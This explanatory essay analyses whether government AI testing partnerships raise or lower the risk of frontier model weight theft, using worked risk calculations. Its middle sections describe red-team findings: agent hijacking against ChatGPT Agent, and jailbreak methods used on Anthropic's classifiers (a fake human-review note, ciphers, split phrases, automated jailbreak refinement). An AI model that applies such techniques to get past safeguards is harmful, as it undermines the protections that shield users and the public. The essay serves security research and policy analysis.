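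Predictable release timing may also help an attacker. Anthropic released major models in June, September and November 2026, so a foreign intelligence service could reasonably guess when testers would have the next one. It could send phishing messages in advance, or get into the testers' network and wait.

A predictable testing window also helps defenders, who can watch the testers' accounts more closely during those weeks and make sure the access keys don't work before or after. Knowing the dates gives little extra help to a state that can stay hidden in a government network for more than a year, as hackers did at Britain's Electoral Commission, because it can wait there until testing starts.

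### The case that they make it harder

Developers have trouble stopping a state's hackers on their own. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that companies lack the government's tools and legal powers. It also warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American officials do. It recommends that intelligence agencies find out who is targeting AI developers and warn the companies quickly, through both classified and public channels.

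Suppose an intelligence agency sees foreign hackers set up a website that imitates a developer's login page. If the agency tells the developer that day, the developer can block the site before any employee types in a password. The developer might never have noticed the preparations itself.

The September advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) is a public example of this kind of help. The agencies told developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and subscriptions with suspiciously heavy use. They also suggested subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training.

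The agencies urged American companies to compare what they saw. The Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and used "transfer stations", gray-market services that hide where a request came from. When one route was blocked, their software switched to another. A single American company might see only a small part of such a campaign, but several companies and the government could piece it together. In November, a joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China made recommendations on sharing threat information.

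Intelligence sharing doesn't depend on testing, however. The September advisory was public, so even a developer that had never given the government a model could read it. A testing partnership might make private warnings faster, because officials and engineers who already work together know whom to call. But the accounts OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST published in September 2025 don't describe a warning about a planned theft. The government would have good reasons to keep such a warning secret, so the benefit could be larger than the public record suggests.

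Partnerships could also force both sides to improve their security. A developer can refuse to open an account until the tester passes a security assessment, and a government can ask the developer to meet a standard in return for a contract or some other benefit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should check how well a company protects its models from theft as well as how the models behave. The auditors would compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These checks would address theft much more directly than further jailbreak testing.

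An audit of the developer's security would produce a list of holes in its network, which would be more useful to a thief who wants the weights than a list of ways around its filters. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could analyze the material and give the auditors a summary.

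Government testers currently have limited power to demand this kind of check. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a warning that, because companies share their models voluntarily, testers have to "stay on their good side". An institute that hopes to see a company's next model may hesitate to complain about that company's server room security. The White House might have put stronger demands in its August framework, but outsiders can't tell because the text is secret.

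CSIS suggests that partnerships could also deter some attackers by making them fear retaliation. A state that breaks into a commercial AI company might expect a mild response, but the same intrusion at a nuclear weapons laboratory could look like preparation for something much worse. CSIS acknowledges that this also makes a dangerous misunderstanding more likely. The argument fits Los Alamos, which runs OpenAI's models, better than it fits CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department doesn't handle nuclear weapons, and foreign intelligence services have already broken into it at least twice.

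### What testers found at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best public evidence for the benefits of testing comes from work in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements at both companies, which the companies described in their own posts on September 12 that year.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on which its user is already logged in. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But it got past those protections about half the time by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions.

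An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Early access only partly explains how CAISI found the flaws. CAISI used that access to learn how the system worked, but attacked the product after its release. A skilled tester with an ordinary account might have found the same flaws, though probably more slowly.

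Starting in May 2025, AISI tested a different part of OpenAI's defenses by trying to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, AISI attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, to some by fixing its policy enforcement, and to others by training its classifiers further.

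AISI reported some product settings that let harmful material in or out without alerting OpenAI's moderation system. It also found jailbreaks that worked against the monitors on every kind of request, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to measure later improvements. AISI concluded that the full system was substantially stronger by the end of testing.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had both institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. The testers got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the request. They also wrote requests in cipher, swapped characters, and split harmful phrases into pieces that looked innocent on their own. One jailbreak was so effective that Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that version.

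The testers also built software that could automatically improve a weak jailbreak. They had recently used it to produce a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account. The institutes may therefore have held a working attack that Anthropic hadn't fully blocked. This finding supports both sides, since it helped Anthropic improve its defenses but also gave a thief something worth stealing from the testers in the meantime.

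### Would these findings stop a thief?

Most of the findings protect users or make a model harder to misuse, but they do little to stop someone from stealing the weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and cheaply undo its training to refuse. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with public weights costs a few thousand dollars of computing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that manipulating a model through prompts, by contrast, doesn't produce a copy free of all constraints.

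CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent has the clearest connection to theft. If an OpenAI engineer had used the product while logged in to an internal website, an attacker might have been able to impersonate the engineer there and read documents or collect passwords. OpenAI doesn't describe anything like this happening, and the weights should have been behind further barriers. But taking over an engineer's account is a plausible first step towards stealing the weights, so fixing the flaws may have made theft slightly harder.

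AISI's work may help OpenAI notice misuse of a stolen key, because a system that flags suspicious accounts can work whether the user is a customer or a thief. It would help less against distillation, because AISI was testing whether the model would help with biological weapons, while a company training a rival model might ask millions of ordinary questions about programming.

Distillation continued after this work, though the partnerships may have made it harder. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot AI extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched only in June 2026. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of that year. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both been working with the institutes for well over a year.

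It's also hard to tell how many of the flaws other people would have found anyway. OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. OpenAI says AISI's special access helped the institute find some failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find, so fixing them protects less against ordinary attackers than the number of reports might suggest. All these accounts come from the companies and institutes involved, which have an interest in presenting the work as a success.

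Testing also takes up the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may not have enough people experienced in setting up secure access for outsiders. If the same engineers also protect the weights, a badly timed test could slightly weaken the developer's own security for a few weeks.

### Calculating the combined risk

A simple calculation shows how much a partnership must improve the developer's security to offset the risk it adds. Let *p* be the chance that a thief steals the model from the developer in a given year, and *q* the chance that a thief steals it from the tester. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is the chance that neither happens.

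Suppose a hostile state has a 10 percent chance of stealing the model from the developer and a 2 percent chance of stealing it from the tester. These figures are invented, since nobody outside the organizations knows the real ones. Without a partnership, the risk of theft is 10 percent. With a partnership that doesn't change the developer's security, it rises to 11.8 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.98).

If the partnership also cuts the developer's risk to 7 percent, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.93 × 0.98, or about 8.9 percent. The model is then safer than it was before testing, even though a thief has two places to attack.

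The partnership leaves the overall risk of theft unchanged when the developer's new risk equals (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). In this example, that is 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2 percent. The developer would have to cut its original risk by a little under a fifth to offset the tester's.

A developer with weak security can more easily offset the theft risk added by sharing a model with a tester. If the tester's risk is 2 percent and the developer's starts at 30 percent, the developer has to lower its own risk only to about 28.6 percent, a cut of about a twentieth. If the developer's risk also starts at 2 percent, it would have to fall to zero. If the tester is less secure than the developer, no improvement by the developer can be enough.

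Some evidence suggests that developers' own risk of theft is high. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the leading companies' security to Swiss cheese, citing a report by Gladstone AI, whose researchers had unusual access to those companies. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with RAND's second security level, which is below the level meant to stop advanced criminal groups, let alone a determined state. Both examples are from 2025, and the companies may have improved since. If they haven't improved much, a partnership that helped them protect their own networks could easily be worth the extra exposure.

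### What each theft would cost

The calculation so far treats every theft as equally bad. That is reasonable only if the tester holds a copy of the weights, because the developer can cancel a stolen account but can't recall stolen weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a state that steals weights could wipe out years of technological advantage.

For hacking ability, the advantage may be closer to months. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. A thief who took its weights in April would have gained five months, still much longer than a stolen account is likely to last.

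An expected-loss calculation can account for these differences by scoring the theft of the weights at 100 and other thefts lower. Before the partnership, a 10 percent chance of losing the weights gives an expected loss of 10. If the theft of a tester's account scores 10 and has a 2 percent chance of happening, the account adds only 0.2. To offset this, the developer would need to cut its own risk from 10 percent to 9.8 percent.

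| What a thief could take from the tester | Invented value of the loss | Developer's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 2 | 9.96% |
| A helpful-only account | 10 | 9.8% |
| A copy of the weights | 100 | 8.2% |

In the last row, the loss of the weights is counted only once if both organizations lose them. That row requires an improvement about nine times as large as the row for the account does, so deciding whether to give a government the weights matters much more than deciding whether to give it an account.

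The values could easily be wrong. If a state used a helpful-only model to find ways into dozens of hospitals and power companies before anyone noticed, a value of 50 might be right for the stolen account, which would make the developer's break-even risk 9 percent. The value of test results would also need to be higher if they included a jailbreak that the developer couldn't fix quickly.

Testing may not bring even the small security improvement needed to offset the risk that an account adds. The published findings are mainly about safeguards, and nobody has shown that they reduced the chance of weight theft by even 0.2 percentage points. They probably did reduce the harm from jailbreaks, which is a good reason to test models but a separate matter from theft.

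### Shared suppliers and attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that break-ins at the two organizations are statistically independent. That is unlikely if both use the same cloud company, login service or network software. The hackers behind the SolarWinds operation, for example, reached thousands of organizations through one supplier's update.

Suppose the developer's risk is still 10 percent and the tester's is still 2 percent, but both figures now include a 1 percent chance that hackers get into both through a shared supplier. The chance of at least one break-in falls from 11.8 percent to about 10.9 percent, because some of the tester's break-ins would have hit the developer anyway. But the chance that both are broken into in the same year rises from 0.2 percent to about 1.1 percent. A thief could then get the weights along with the tester's notes on how to use them for hacking.

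A partnership can also give an intruder a new path between the two organizations. An intruder at the institute might send the developer an infected file from a tester's real email address, and the developer's staff would have little reason to distrust it. If half of break-ins at the institute led to a theft of the developer's weights that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the developer's risk would rise from 10 percent to 11 percent. In the example above, this would add a larger loss than the stolen account itself.

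If the developer improves its security, a hostile state may assign its best people to attack the tester instead, as CSIS's argument about softer links suggests. In the earlier example, the partnership cut the developer's risk to 7 percent. If the tester's risk rose from 2 to 5 percent because of this shift, the total would be about 11.7 percent, which is worse than having no partnership. With the developer at 7 percent, the partnership helps only if the tester's risk stays below about 3.2 percent. These totals again treat the two thefts as equally bad, but an attacker who moved to a tester without the weights would gain much less.

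### When each side is right

Partnerships make theft easier when the government holds a copy of the weights and guards it no better than the developer does, or when an intruder can get from the tester's systems into the developer's. A developer that is already very secure has the most to lose, because the tests can't improve its security enough to make up for another weak point.

There is a good case that testing partnerships make it easier for a hostile state to steal things other than the weights, even when the developer keeps the weights. Without the partnership, a government institute wouldn't hold testers' keys or details of unfixed jailbreaks. If a central agency keeps this material for several companies long after the tests end, a hostile state has a reason to keep trying to steal it.

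Partnerships make theft harder when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, limits what the tester's account can do, and gets help that protects those servers. A timely warning about a planned break-in could be enough help, as could an inspection that finds an unprotected route to the weights, if the developer closes that route before a thief steals the inspector's notes.

A testing partnership is more likely to make theft harder if the tester's access ends promptly, because a security fix can keep protecting the developer for years afterward. If the government in the example deleted its copy of the weights after 30 days, the risk of theft from the government would fall from 2 percent to about 0.16 percent. The developer would then only need to cut its own risk from 10 percent to about 9.85 percent to keep the overall risk the same as without the partnership.
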